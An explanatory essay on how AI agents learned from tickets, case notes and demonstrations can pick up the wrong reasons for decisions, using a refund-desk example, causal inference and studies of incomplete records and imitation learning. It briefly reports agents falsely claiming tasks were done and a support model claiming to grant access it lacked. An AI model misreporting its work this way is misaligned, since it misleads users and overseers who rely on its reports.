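# Decisions in work records that depend on context the records never captured

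## How an agent can learn the wrong reason from an accurate record

Work records are the traces that work leaves in an organization's systems, such as tickets, approvals, case notes and entries in a customer database. Companies now use them to build AI agents, which are programs that run on a language model and take actions such as answering a ticket or granting a refund. They hope that an agent with enough past decisions to learn from will decide roughly as experienced staff do. But people often decide on grounds that never enter the record, such as a phone call or a promise to a customer. Unrecorded context is anything that influenced a decision but is missing from the records the learner gets. Misattribution is a learner's mistake about which factors led a person to act. An agent can learn the wrong reason for a decision even when every ticket records the customer, amount and decision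 correctly.

### A refund desk

In a constructed example, a company gets equal numbers of refund requests from premium and standard customers, and one approver decides them all. She bases her decisions on whether a salesperson promised the customer a refund by phone, which she hears about. She approves 95% of the requests that come with a promise and 5% of the others. Salespeople have promised refunds for 60% of premium requests and 10% of standard ones. The ticket records the customer's tier and the decision, but nobody writes down the promises.

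The approval rates in the records follow directly:

- premium: 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 59%
- standard: 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 14%

Anyone reading these tickets would think that the approver favors premium customers. In fact she never looks at the tier.

Suppose an agent learns from the tickets the obvious policy of approving premium requests and refusing standard ones. Measured against the promises, it is right about the 60% of premium requests that had one and the 90% of standard requests that did not. Overall, it is right 75% of the time, compared with 95% for the approver. That is respectable for a rule with a single input, and a busy company might well accept it.

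Then the sales team shifts its focus to standard customers, so promises now exist for 10% of premium requests and 60% of standard ones. The agent is right about 10% of the premium requests and 40% of the standard ones, or 25% overall, which is worse than random guessing. The approver is still right 95% of the time because she still goes by whether a promise was made.

| | Promises mostly to premium customers | Promises mostly to standard customers |
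|---|---|---|
| Approver's approval rate, premium | 59% | 14% |
| Approver's approval rate, standard | 14% | 59% |
| Approver in line with promises | 95% | 95% |
| Agent that goes by tier | 75% | 25% |
| Agent that refuses everyone | 65% | 65% |

The last row shows a baseline agent that refuses every request. Promises cover 35% of requests in both periods, so this agent is right 65% of the time in both. An agent that goes by tier scores ten percentage points above that baseline under the old arrangement and forty below it after the arrangement reverses.

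### Correlation, cause and intervention

Tier and approval are correlated at the refund desk, meaning that knowing one helps to guess the other. Tier causes approval only if changing the tier would change the chance of approval. *Causal Machine Learning*, a survey by Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), illustrates the difference with an espresso machine. The barometer reading is a good guide to the pressure in the boiler, but forcing the needle to zero doesn't change the pressure. The standard notation for such an intervention is do(X), which means setting the variable X from outside rather than observing the value it happened to take.

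To apply this to the refund desk one needs some account of why the promises cluster. Say that account managers keep in touch with long-standing clients, sell those clients premium contracts, and also make them promises on the phone. The two quantities then come apart:

- P(approve | tier) = Σ P(approve | promise) × P(promise | tier)
- P(approve | do(tier)) = Σ P(approve | promise) × P(promise)

Both sums run over the two possibilities, promise and no promise. The first gives the 59% and 14% approval rates in the records. The second gives the approval rate if we pick requests at random from the whole pool and set the customer's tier to premium. The upgrade creates no promises, so the overall promise rate of 35% still applies, and the approval rate is 0.35 × 0.95 + 0.65 × 0.05 = 36.5%. Setting the tier to standard also gives 36.5%, so the gap of 45 percentage points in the records disappears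 under intervention.

The account manager's relationship with the client is what statisticians call a confounder: it influences the tier and, by way of the promise, the approval. Kaddour and colleagues give a medical version, in which a doctor prescribes expensive treatments to very ill patients and cheap ones to healthier patients. Even if the treatments work equally well, the expensive one will go with worse outcomes. An analyst who has the patients' prior health on file can compare like with like and the illusion disappears. The same would work at the refund desk if the tickets had a field for promises, because among promised requests the approval rate is 95% in both tiers. Without that field the tickets cannot settle whether tier matters, and collecting more of them does not help. (A learner can also latch onto a wrong reason when the true cause is visible in its data, which is a separate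 problem with separate remedies.)

Tier does predict approval, so it would be odd to blame the learning algorithm for using it. As Kaddour and colleagues point out, leaving a useful association out of a model wastes information, unless someone has chosen to exclude it. The company makes the mistake when it takes a prediction of what the approver will do and uses it as a policy for deciding what to approve.

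### Three routes from records to agents

The survey *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) covers further training of the model, memory, and reusable skills. Within memory, *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes stores of raw past cases from general rules that a system derives from many cases. For work records, this gives a developer three options: training a model on them, having the agent look up similar cases when a new one arrives, or having a language model read them and write down the rules.

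The first route usually takes the form of behavioral cloning, in which a model learns to predict from the record what a person did, then acts on its predictions. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the procedure as collecting a dataset of expert decisions, for instance from a human operator's logs, choosing a model, and training it to minimize a loss, which measures how far its predictions are from what the expert did. A common choice is the negative log-likelihood, which penalizes the model for giving low probability to the action the expert took. At the refund desk, this loss is smallest when the model gives premium requests a 59% chance of approval and standard requests 14%. The model has then learned everything the tickets contain, and turning those probabilities into yes or no produces the agent that decides by tier.

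Barezi, Kabuo and Nerella (2026), in *Before the Ticket*, trained a small language model on 11,244 pairs of questions and resolutions from old support tickets at Purdue University's research computing center. Many of the resolutions described actions an engineer had taken, such as adding the user to a queue or raising a storage quota. A model that imitates such replies will tell users that it has granted them access when it has no power to do so. The paper describes the biggest quality risk as "faithful reproduction of the wrong thing". The team had a language model rewrite these replies as instructions for requesting the change, then filtered out what the rewriting had missed, though their first filter still let through about 3% of the offending answers. This failure differs slightly from the refund agent's, since the engineers' reasons were not in question. In both cases, a reply made sense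 because of something about its writer that did not carry over with the text alone.

ASTRA (Javaji, Trabelsi and colleagues, 2026), a system for diagnosing faults in telecom networks, retrieves similar cases from a database of about 130,000 past tickets. For each new ticket, it finds up to 80 similar ones, and a language model re-ranks them and keeps at most five. For the two best matches, the system also retrieves the investigating engineers' notes, where those exist. Other components read the equipment's logs and search the technical documentation, and a final step writes a report on the cause and the fix.

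On 987 real tickets, 59.9% of ASTRA's reports named the right area of the fault or better, and only 11.7% got the exact cause or close to it. The reports were much clearer than they were accurate, averaging 4.94 out of 5 for clarity and 2.63 for accuracy. Of the 396 least accurate reports, 271 blamed a plausible component that was not the culprit. Javaji and colleagues attribute this to the engineers having live debugging sessions, while ASTRA had logs, documents and precedents. Revising the reports over several rounds did not help, as accuracy went from 2.72 to 2.63 on the tickets that went through every round. Some of the shortfall has a more ordinary explanation, because ASTRA lacked readings from the hardware and did worst on hardware faults. Another caveat is that a language model did the scoring. The errors also concern why equipment failed, so they are not misattribution in the strict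 sense. Still, ASTRA was in the same position as the refund agent, because the tickets hold the conclusion but part of what led to it happened elsewhere.

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested three agents in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* and found that when a new task resembled a stored one, the agent's output tended to resemble the stored output too. They call this experience-following. Agents repeat stored mistakes as well as good practice: an agent for querying health records got 13% of tasks right when it stored everything it had done, and 39% when it stored only the runs that had turned out correct. Filtering out incorrect decisions would not help at the refund desk, where nearly all the stored decisions are correct. If the refund agent retrieved five past tickets of the same tier and followed the majority, it would approve about two in three premium requests and one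 in fifty standard ones, and the promises would have no effect on which ones it approved.

The third route has the advantage that a person can read the result. *Trace2Policy* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes work at the logistics company SF Express, where auditors rule on who is liable for damaged parcels. A language model turned 476 records of two experts' decisions into 62 written rules. Across five models, agents using the first version of these rules made the right decision 69.2% of the time on average, compared with 70.3% for agents with no rules. Some of what the rules lacked was knowledge of the auditors' conventions. For instance, the auditors knew that the prefix "C:" in a reviewer's comment meant that the reviewer was reassigning liability, which amounts to approving the request, but the records didn't explain this.

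Bringing such things out took eight rounds of checking the rules against the auditors' decisions, and accuracy rose to 78.9% on the cases used for the checking. On 139 other cases, one strong model scored 82.7% with no rules, 74.1% with the first version and 77.2% with the refined one. Zha and colleagues think that the models followed the written rules even where they would have decided better without them. At the refund desk, a similar document would contain a line like "approve refunds for premium customers". A manager could at least object to that line, but it also looks like company policy, even though it only describes a pattern in the tickets.

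### When the circumstances change

The refund agent fell from 75% to 25% because of a distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training records and those the agent meets in use. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) lists the main kinds. A covariate shift is a change in P(X), the distribution of the recorded features. A label shift is a change in P(Y), the distribution of outcomes. A concept shift is a change in P(Y | X), the distribution of outcomes given the recorded features, so the same recorded case now calls for a different answer.

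The refund desk has a pure concept shift. Before and after the shift, half the requests come from premium customers and the approver grants 36.5% of all requests, so neither P(X) nor P(Y) changes. A dashboard that tracked the customer mix and her overall approval rate would show two flat lines, even though the approval rates for the two tiers had swapped.

Reddy and colleagues trace such shifts to changes in unobserved factors that influence the features, the outcome or both. There is reason to expect these shifts in work records in particular. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) contrasts images, which people label the same way wherever they appear, with tabular data, where missing variables and hidden confounders make changes in P(Y | X) common. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) deliberately creates such a shift by leaving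 education out of a model's inputs. The model, trained on people in West Virginia, does worse in Maryland, where people differ in schooling from West Virginians who match them in the remaining columns.

Agents that rely on retrieval have the same weakness. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had agents complete a task with a piece of software, such as a task list in which priority 1 is the highest. They then reversed the meaning of the number without announcing it and set a similar task. The documentation gave the range of allowed values but not their meanings. Agents with no earlier experience succeeded 63% of the time, and agents whose experience was still valid succeeded 100% of the time. Agents whose records had been correct when made but were now outdated succeeded 23% of the time, and they reported the task as done in 92% of their failures.

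Simply hiding the tier from the agent would be too hasty, because the tier is its only clue to the promises. Reddy and colleagues find that extra features that don't cause the outcome can make a model more robust, provided they carry information about the hidden factor. A log of outgoing sales calls would help the refund agent a lot, even if it didn't record what anyone said.

### Why a good score on held-out records does not reveal the error

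The standard way to check a trained model is to set some records aside, train on the rest, and test the model on the records it has not seen. The refund agent agrees with the approver on 59% of held-out premium tickets and 86% of standard ones, or 72.5% overall, and no model given only the tier can do better. This check shows that the agent has not memorized its training data, but not whether it learned the right reason for the decisions. The held-out tickets come from the same desk and the same months as the training tickets, so promises correlate with tier in the same way in both sets.

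At a second desk, the approver ignores phone calls and really does favor premium customers. She approves 59% of their requests and 14% of the rest, based only on tier. Her tickets are statistically identical to the first approver's, so any score computed from tickets will be the same for both desks, apart from chance variation. Yet changing a customer's tier would greatly affect the second approver's decisions and have no effect on the first's. Kaddour and colleagues state the general principle that what one can observe does not determine what would happen under intervention. Both desks have the same modest ceiling of 72.5%, so even a careful engineer cannot conclude from that figure that a variable is missing, as one is at the first desk but not at the second.

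An agent can score higher without having learned a better reason. Suppose that promises had existed for 95% of premium requests and 5% of standard ones. The agent that goes by tier would then agree with 90.5% of held-out decisions and match the promises 95% of the time, as often as the approver does. If promises then shifted to 5% of premium requests and 95% of standard ones, the agent would be right only 5% of the time. The more closely tier tracks promises in the recorded cases, the higher the agent scores and the more its accuracy can drop if that relationship changes.

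Held-out scores can diverge from performance in use even when nothing is hidden from the model. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, explains that a small slip can take a robot into situations its demonstrations never covered, so low imitation error does not guarantee success. In *KlaskTron-IL*, Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) measured a similar effect with a simulated robot that plays a tabletop game. When they increased the demonstrations from 80,000 time steps to 5 million, the share of variation in the expert's moves that the model could predict rose from 0.44 to 0.67, but its results in play did not improve. They attribute this to errors compounding from one move to the next, which is a different problem from misattribution but also does not show up in held-out scores.

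At Purdue, the score on 400 held-out tickets also rewarded resemblance to the records. It measured how similar the model's answers were in meaning to the staff's resolutions, and training raised it from 0.06 to 0.27. Barezi and colleagues note that part of this gain was to be expected, because the model was trained on the same kind of text it was scored against. When two other language models graded the answers for correctness, one rated the trained model far above the untrained original and the other rated it slightly below.

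Testing the refund agent on tickets from after the promises moved would show that it had learned the wrong reason, because its agreement with the approver would drop from 72.5% to 27.5%. This test works only if the approver is still deciding cases on her own. If the agent has taken over the job, the new tickets record the agent's own decisions, so it agrees with them perfectly.

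## What work records leave out of a decision

The promises made at the refund desk are missing from the tickets because nobody wrote them down. Decisive facts go missing from work records in other ways too, and the remedy depends on how they went missing. A missing fact counts as unrecorded context only if it had a bearing on the decision and is absent from the records the learner gets. An email confirming a promise is unrecorded context for an agent trained only on tickets, but not once the company adds the mailbox to the training data.

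### Four kinds of unrecorded context

Some events are never recorded in any system. For example, two colleagues may settle a case in the hallway, or a salesperson may make a promise by phone, and only the people involved know about it.

Other facts are recorded, but in another system. In *Recordkeeping Practices of Nurses in Hospitals*, Ngin found that nurses keep administrative documents, most of which enter the patient's medical record, and clinical working notes, most of which don't. The nurses find the working notes more useful. In software companies, the other system is often a chat tool. For *Smells Depend on the Context* (2026), Montgomery, Lüders and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 companies about issue trackers, which hold a software team's tickets. Ten mentioned disconnected systems, and one described "multiple sources of truth: Slack, Jira, etc." Slack is a chat tool,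 and Jira is an issue tracker.

People also fill in fields wrongly, which can do more damage than leaving them blank because a wrong entry looks like any other entry. Montgomery and colleagues heard that people who are unsure about a field either skip it or enter something incorrect. One participant said that the official process suits 90% of cases and that staff have to "cheat the process" for the rest. Similarly, a salesperson who loses a deal may pick the wrong reason from a menu.

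The last kind of context that work records leave out is know-how that people cannot put into words. Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield (2022), in *Holding AI to Account*, describe the "professional vision" with which radiologists read mammograms, where a spot may look suspicious because of the features around it. A loan officer's impression of a borrower is similar, and is an example of what economists call soft information.

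The boundaries between these kinds are not always obvious. Suppose the phone system recorded the salesperson's promise, but nobody linked the recording to the ticket. For an agent that learns from tickets, the promise is a fact held in another system. If the company gives the agent its whole call archive, the promise is no longer unrecorded context, because the agent now has the recording. The agent still has to find one call among thousands without a ticket number to search by. Better search tools could help with that, but they can't find a hallway conversation that nobody recorded.

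A blank field shows only that the fact is somewhere else or nowhere. An unchanged default can amount to a wrong entry, since "priority: normal" looks like a judgment even if no one made one. A reason that a clerk would rather not write down is not know-how in this sense, because she could explain it to a colleague who asked.

Know-how is the hardest kind of context to classify. A radiologist may be unable to say what makes a shadow suspicious, but a learner given the same images and her verdicts can pick up the pattern without an explanation. Know-how is mainly a problem when people apply it to something the records don't contain, such as an applicant's manner in an interview.

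### Ten bugs at Microsoft

*The Secret Life of Bugs* (2009), a field study by Aranda and Venolia, shows in unusual detail how much work records leave out. They reconstructed the histories of ten software bugs at Microsoft. They picked nine at random from those that three product divisions had just closed, and asked customer support for a tenth that had started with a customer's complaint. For each bug, they collected the record and contacted whoever had touched it last. Those people pointed them to other people, emails and documents, and they worked backwards until they reached the start of the bug's history. They interviewed 26 people.

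Each history had four versions. The first contained what software could extract from the bug record. The second added what software could extract from email and other repositories. For the third, a person read these traces and worked out the connections between them. For instance, a note that a fix won't address some group's concerns suggests an earlier discussion with that group, which the person can then look for. The fourth added the interviews.

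The table shows how many events they could list in each version. The last column adds up their figures for the ten bugs.

| Evidence used | Customer complaint | Security bug | "Won't Fix" bug | All ten bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug record, processed by software | 17 | 11 | 4 | 103 |
| Plus email and other repositories | 78 | 11 | 4 | 315 |
| Plus a person's reading of the traces | 149 | 138 | 5 | 519 |
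| Plus interviews | 220 | 138 | 5 | 617 |

The number of known events for the bug that began with a customer complaint rose from 17 to 220. Three large bugs dominate the totals, though, so the last column exaggerates the gap for a typical bug. For the other seven bugs combined, the bug records contained 56 of 118 events, and adding email and other repositories raised that to 107.

In 2009, a person had to do the reading needed to get from the second row to the third. A language model can now do much of that reading, so an agent with access to every system might get most of the way to the third row, but it would still lack a good deal of information. Aranda and Venolia found that the bug records were wrong or misleading in seven of the ten cases and incomplete in all ten. Even all the electronic traces together omitted important details in nine cases.

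Some of the errors would mislead anyone trying to learn how the work gets done. One bug was resolved before its record existed. The records of two others stayed open long after the bugs were resolved, because the person who should have closed them forgot. In another case, a developer submitted hundreds of lines of new code soon after someone found the bug. He had copied them from the code of his old company, which Microsoft had bought, but someone reading only the record would think he had written them very quickly.

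To see how common such problems were, Aranda and Venolia sent a survey to 1,500 Microsoft developers, testers and program managers and got 110 replies. Respondents reread the record and any emails about the last bug they had played a main part in resolving, then answered questions about it. One in ten said the resolution field, which shows how the bug was closed, was inaccurate. The root cause was missing, incomplete or inaccurate in 26% of cases, and the description of the corrective action in 35%.

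The answers about people were worse. The official owner was driving the work only 34% of the time, and in 11% of cases had nothing to do with the bug. In 10% of cases the main people who worked on it did not appear in the record at all. An agent that learned ticket assignment from the owner field would often send new tickets to the wrong person.

The response rate was only 7.3%, and people with strong feelings about record-keeping may have been more likely to answer. The survey probably understates the problem on at least one point. No respondent counted more than 15 people directly involved in their bug, but three of the ten bugs Aranda and Venolia traced had more than 15. They think participants see only part of a bug's footprint.

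All the data came from a single company. Aranda and Venolia argue the gap should exist elsewhere too, since it depends on how much information a company can easily capture electronically. They suggest it may be smaller in open-source projects, where people often never meet and do most of their work in writing. Their study was also about how people coordinate, so many of the missing events may not have affected any decision.

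### What the interviews added

The "why" questions were probably the hardest to answer without talking to the participants. One of the ten bugs was marked "Won't Fix" when it should have been "By Design". Either label lets a team close the ticket without changing any code, so the mistake may have done little harm at the time. But "Won't Fix" means the product has a fault that the team has decided not to fix, while "By Design" means the product works as intended. An agent that learned from this record would count the bug as a fault not worth fixing, and might then give too little weight to real faults that resemble it.

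Even a complete log of events can leave out the reasons for them. The researchers needed interviews to find out why the field was wrong, though the interviews added no events to the five they already knew about. Interviews also revealed why a tester filed a bug that she suspected was a false alarm, while the number of known events for that bug stayed at 12.

Another bug went to a triage group, which meets to decide which bugs deserve work, and the group concluded that it should not be fixed. At the time the team held these meetings every day, face to face, and spent a minute or less on most bugs. The record listed the resolution as "By Design" but had no link to a specification. In another case, a developer made one colleague a required reviewer of his fix and a second colleague an optional one. An agent that copied his choices would learn the names but not why one review was required and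 the other optional.

Interviews can recover what was said in a hallway conversation or explain why a field in a record is wrong, if they happen before people forget. They are less useful for know-how that people cannot put into words, so the study may miss some of it.

### Good reasons for poor records

Aranda and Venolia judged Microsoft's records to be at least as thorough as those of comparable companies, so careless staff seem unlikely to explain the gaps. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel offered another explanation in his 1967 essay "Good organizational reasons for 'bad' clinical records". Procter and colleagues recount that he and Egon Bittner studied the files of a psychiatric clinic in California in the 1950s and found that most lacked seemingly important information. Garfinkel concluded that the staff left these gaps because they were following the clinic's procedures as they understood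 them.

He distinguishes two uses of a file. An actuarial record should let a stranger work out what happened to each patient and compare one case with another. By that standard the clinic's files were poor. But they also served as the record of a therapeutic contract between clinic and patient, and for that purpose they were adequate for readers who worked there. Those readers knew the patients and the colleagues who had written the entries from past dealings, and they understood how the clinic ran and how its staff read a file, so they could fill in what a brief entry left out.

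An AI agent that learns from case notes makes an actuarial use of them without having worked at the clinic. Garfinkel's argument would lead one to expect shorthand like the prefix "C:" at SF Express, which the auditors understood but the records did not explain. Berg and Bowker (1996), in *The Multiple Bodies of the Medical Record*, describe a doctor's daily entry on a Dutch cancer ward that includes the single word "Origin?". The doctor was asking about a fever, which the entry doesn't mention. Still, the same patient's record runs to about 120 pages, and Berg and Bowker stress that a newly arrived oncologist, who already knows how such a ward works, could do very little without it.

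If Garfinkel is right, telling staff to be more thorough will not help much while their readers are colleagues who don't need the extra detail. Having different readers changes what people write, though not always for the better. *Impact of Patient Online Record Access on Documentation* (Meier-Diedrich, Lyckblad and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies of what happened after patients could read their notes online. The notes became easier to read, but many clinicians reported writing less openly, and some kept parallel notes elsewhere. Only eight of the studies examined the notes themselves, so the evidence on candor is mostly clinicians' own reports.

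Hospital ward rounds allow a more direct measurement. For *Lost in transcription*, Treloar, Ting and colleagues (2025) filmed 135 rounds by surgical teams at two Australian hospitals and compared what people said with what an intern wrote in the case notes. They classed a point as major if leaving it out would probably affect the patient's progress or delay discharge, and as minor if it was relevant but leaving it out would do little or no harm. Their example of a minor point is a doctor talking through how to reach a decision, rather than the decision itself.

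The notes omitted 28.3% of the 1,230 major points and contradicted another 4.1%. They omitted 40.6% of the 545 minor points, but those included other things besides reasoning, so 40.6% is not the omission rate for reasons alone. The definitions still fit Garfinkel's account well, because the next shift has to know what the surgeon decided and can usually manage without knowing why. In one round the surgeon wanted the urinary drain out because every line is an infection risk. According to the note, the catheter and drain are to stay in, and no reason is given, so a learner reading it would not find out what the surgeon decided or why.

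The interns worked in similar conditions, but their accuracy on major points ranged from 35.5% to 88.9%, so custom does not explain everything. More experienced interns did no better. The staff and patients knew about the camera, and Treloar and colleagues suspect that notes are worse when no one is observing.

Notes also capture some types of information more completely than others. *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?*, a 2009 systematic review, includes a comparison of medical records with audio recordings of consultations. The records captured 83% of blood pressure measurements, but only 31% of advice on quitting smoking and 29% of counseling about alcohol. They rarely showed advice that had not been given. A learner could therefore reasonably trust an entry about smoking advice, but could infer very little from a missing entry.

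### Open source, remote work and transcripts

Open-source projects are a natural place to test whether people who work in writing leave better records. *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature* (Wilson, 2013) describes a study by Kim Herzig, Sascha Just and Andreas Zeller as a large-scale replication of the Microsoft work. The researchers examined more than 7,000 issue reports from five open-source projects by hand and found that 33.8% of the bug reports were not about bugs, but had led to new features, documentation updates or internal restructuring of the code. This replicates only part of the Microsoft study, because it covers wrong entries but not conversations or missing reasons.

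More recent evidence comes from pull requests, proposed code changes that a project's maintainers accept or reject. Several studies have tried to find out why maintainers reject pull requests written by AI agents. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), 59 of 92 rejected requests had no explanatory comment or discussion. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) compares requests from agents and humans, and 67.9% of its sample had no clear feedback on why the request was rejected.

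*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports lower figures. The reason was unknown for 47 of 153 rejected requests from the agent Devin and 40 of 113 from OpenAI's Codex. The figures may be lower partly because this study also accepted signs such as failing tests as evidence of a reason. Failing tests are sensible evidence, but the maintainer may have had another reason for rejecting the change.

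Some recorded rejections may have no reason behind them. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 600 rejected requests and found that 228 had no meaningful interaction with a human reviewer, often because they sat idle for a long time or software closed them automatically. A learner that treated all 228 as deliberate rejections would sometimes be looking for the reasons behind a decision nobody had made. Maintainers may also feel less obliged to explain themselves to an AI agent than to a human contributor, so the figures might not apply to human colleagues. Even so, they suggest that working in writing does not ensure that reasons are written down.

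When a team works remotely, more of its conversations move from the hallway to chat and video calls, where they leave an electronic trace. Automatic transcription also creates a record, held in another system, of meetings that would otherwise have left none. The ward-round study by Treloar and colleagues gives some idea of the possible gain. The notes omitted 28.3% of major points and 40.6% of minor points, all of which an agent would have had from the study's full transcripts.

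But the agent would need the transcripts themselves, and a company may keep only a summary. The same problem arises with AI scribes, which listen to a medical consultation and draft the note. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (2025) rates their notes for both comprehensiveness and conciseness, and a doctor's spoken reasoning is easy to cut for conciseness. Even a full transcript covers only what people said during the recording. If the salesperson had phoned the refund approver before a recorded meeting, the transcript might show only that the approver said yes.

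## Causal confusion when the true cause is visible

Better transcripts would capture more of the real reasons, but an agent can learn the wrong reason even when the right one is in its data. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) calls this problem causal misidentification and defines it as "the phenomenon whereby cloned policies fail by misidentifying the causes of expert actions". A policy is a rule that turns what an agent observes into an action, and a cloned policy is one learned through behavioral cloning.

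In de Haan and colleagues' setting, the learner observes a list of variables at each moment, X1 to Xn, that includes everything the expert's decision depended on. The expert's action A depends on some of these variables, which are the causes. The rest are called nuisance variables, and the learner is not told which are which.

### The brake light

In their example, a car has a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Two models learn from images of the same drives, one with the dashboard visible and the other with it masked. Both fit the training data well. On the road, the model trained with the dashboard masked drives well, but the other drives badly because it has learned to brake only when the light is on.

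Such a rule can score well. Suppose a drive of 10,000 video frames includes ten stops, and the light always lags the brake by one frame. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only on the first frame of each stop and the first frame after it, so it agrees with the driver on 99.8% of frames. When the rule drives the car, it never brakes, because the light cannot come on until the car brakes.

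de Haan and colleagues describe the situation with a causal graph, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first influences the second. The previous state and the previous action have arrows to every variable in the present state, but only the real causes have arrows to the present action. A pedestrian who was in the road a moment ago made the driver brake, which turned on the light. The pedestrian is usually still there now, so the driver keeps braking. The light and the braking therefore go together even though the light has no influence on the driver. The previous state and action are the confounder here, like the account manager's relationship with the client at the refund desk.

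The correlation does no harm on recorded drives, because it also holds in the held-out frames. Once the model is driving, its own actions determine whether the light is on, and the correlation no longer holds. De Haan and colleagues treat any such change in the state as an intervention, so a robust policy needs P(A | do(X)), the chance that the expert would take action A if someone set the state to X. Setting a variable by hand disconnects it from its usual causes. If a passenger could switch on the brake light, for instance, the driver would not respond by braking. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a learner that gets P(A | do(X)) right must have identified the correct causes.

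### Adding the previous action

To produce the effect on purpose, the researchers gave models the previous action as an extra input in five tasks. In MountainCar, a car has to get up a hill, and Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot. The other three tasks were the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown, where the researchers printed a symbol for the previous action on the screen. The demonstrations came from programs trained by trial and error, not from people. For comparison, the researchers trained identical networks on the same demonstrations without the previous action.

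All the policies reached near-zero error on held-out expert data. Policies that weren't given the previous action as input approached the expert's performance as the number of demonstrations grew. Those that were given it needed many more demonstrations to perform equally well, or never did. In Pong, the policy given the previous action had lower held-out error but scored lower in play.

For a more realistic case, de Haan and colleagues reproduce results from *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Devin and colleagues, 2019). The models in that paper learned to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V by imitating the game's navigation system. One version was also given the path the car had just taken.

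| | Without history | With history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out data (lower is better) | 0.989 | 0.834 |
| Average distance between interventions | 268.95 | 144.92 |
| Interventions per 100 m | 1.30 | 2.94 |
| Collisions per 100 m | 3.38 | 6.49 |

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the expert's actions. In an intervention, the game's AI took over because the car had stopped or got stuck, so the second row doesn't show the total distance driven. Wang and colleagues give no unit for that row. The value of 269 doesn't fit the natural guess of meters, because 1.30 interventions per 100 m would put them about 77 m apart. Averaging over runs may account for some of the mismatch. It is safer to rely on the ratio, which shows that the model with history went a little over half as far between interventions.

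de Haan and colleagues call this strong evidence that the problem is common in realistic settings. Wang and colleagues had a plainer explanation, that behavioral cloning tends to overfit the expert's data. They also found that adding a rough road map cut the distance to 219, and a map is not a side effect of anything the driver did. Extra inputs can evidently hurt for other reasons, although the map did not improve the held-out score as the history did.

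### Finding the causes by trial

If each of n variables may or may not be a cause, there are 2^n possible sets of causes. Hopper has 14 variables, so it has 16,384 sets. De Haan and colleagues train one network to cover all the sets, rather than a separate policy for each. During training, a random string of n zeros and ones hides the variables marked zero. The network also receives the string, so it can distinguish a hidden value from a real zero. After training, choosing a string selects the policy that uses only the variables marked one.

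They then look for the best string in one of two ways:

- **Expert queries.** They run a mixture of the policies and collect the states it reaches. They pick out the states where policies using different variables disagree most, and ask the expert what to do there. Sets of variables whose policies match the answers gain weight.
- **Trial runs.** They choose a set of variables, let its policy attempt the task once, and note the total reward. Then they repeat this, favoring variables that have gone with high rewards.

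Both versions fit a linear regression that gives each variable its own weight. Every result is then evidence about all the variables at once, so neither version has to try every set of variables.

Better analysis of the demonstrations would not have been enough to identify the true causes. In MountainCar, the researchers measured how much each variable added to a prediction of the expert's action once the previous state and action were known. The two real causes added 0.013 and 0.019 bits and the nuisance variable added 0.027, so anyone using a standard test would have concluded that none of them was a cause. Each variable added little because the present state is almost entirely determined by the previous one.

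On MountainCar and Hopper, tens of trial runs were enough to identify the correct causes and restore most of the lost performance. For the Atari games, the researchers first had to compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers. Trial runs then improved performance in all three games, and in Pong and UpNDown it matched that of a policy trained on compressed images without the symbol.

De Haan and colleagues compared the targeted expert queries with DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), a standard remedy for errors in imitation learning. DAgger runs the learner, asks the expert what to do in the states it reaches, adds the answers to the training data and retrains. To reach similar rewards, DAgger needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper, far more than the targeted approach. But the targeted queries closed only part of the gap on those two tasks and were ineffective on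 the Atari games. They suggest that agreement with the expert is an imperfect predictor of a high score.

The method also works best when each input stands for one thing. When the researchers scrambled MountainCar's inputs so that every number mixed causes with nuisance variables, the reward fell from -137 to -145 with trial runs and from -140 to -165 with expert queries. The method therefore suits a ticket with separate fields better than a camera image. Trial runs are also limited because they find the inputs that earn the most reward, which may not be the ones the human used. Before using them, an office would have to decide what counts as reward.

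### Causes or distribution shift?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, agree that these failures happen but think causal confusion is the wrong diagnosis. They argue that the learner in these experiments sees every relevant variable, so there is no true confounding. In the brake-light case, the driver brakes in every frame with a pedestrian in the road, whether the light is on or off. Once X includes the pedestrian, P(A | X) already equals P(A | do(X)). Given unlimited data with every combination of pedestrian and light, plain behavioral cloning would learn to ignore the light.

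They attribute the confusion to limited data or a model too simple to represent the expert's policy. Either leaves some error, concentrated where the misleading variable doesn't match the expert's action, such as the first frame of each stop. Feedback then makes the error worse, because if the car fails to brake, its brake light stays off, which leads it to fail to brake again.

This can lead to many mistakes over a long task. If a policy errs on a fraction ε of the expert's states and the task has T steps, the worst-case number of mistakes grows with T²ε for behavioral cloning and with Tε for DAgger. With an error rate of 1% and 20 steps, T²ε is 4 and Tε is 0.2.

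When a cause is missing from the data, as at the refund desk, Spencer and colleagues accept the causal account and expect poor performance even with unlimited data. They also grant that de Haan's method can need much less expert help than DAgger. They object that it still needs an expert on hand, but they overlook the trial runs, which need only a reward. Their own alternative uses stored demonstrations and a simulator to correct for the difference between the states the learner visits and those the expert visited. This can work without new expert answers if the expert at least occasionally visits every state the learner will reach.

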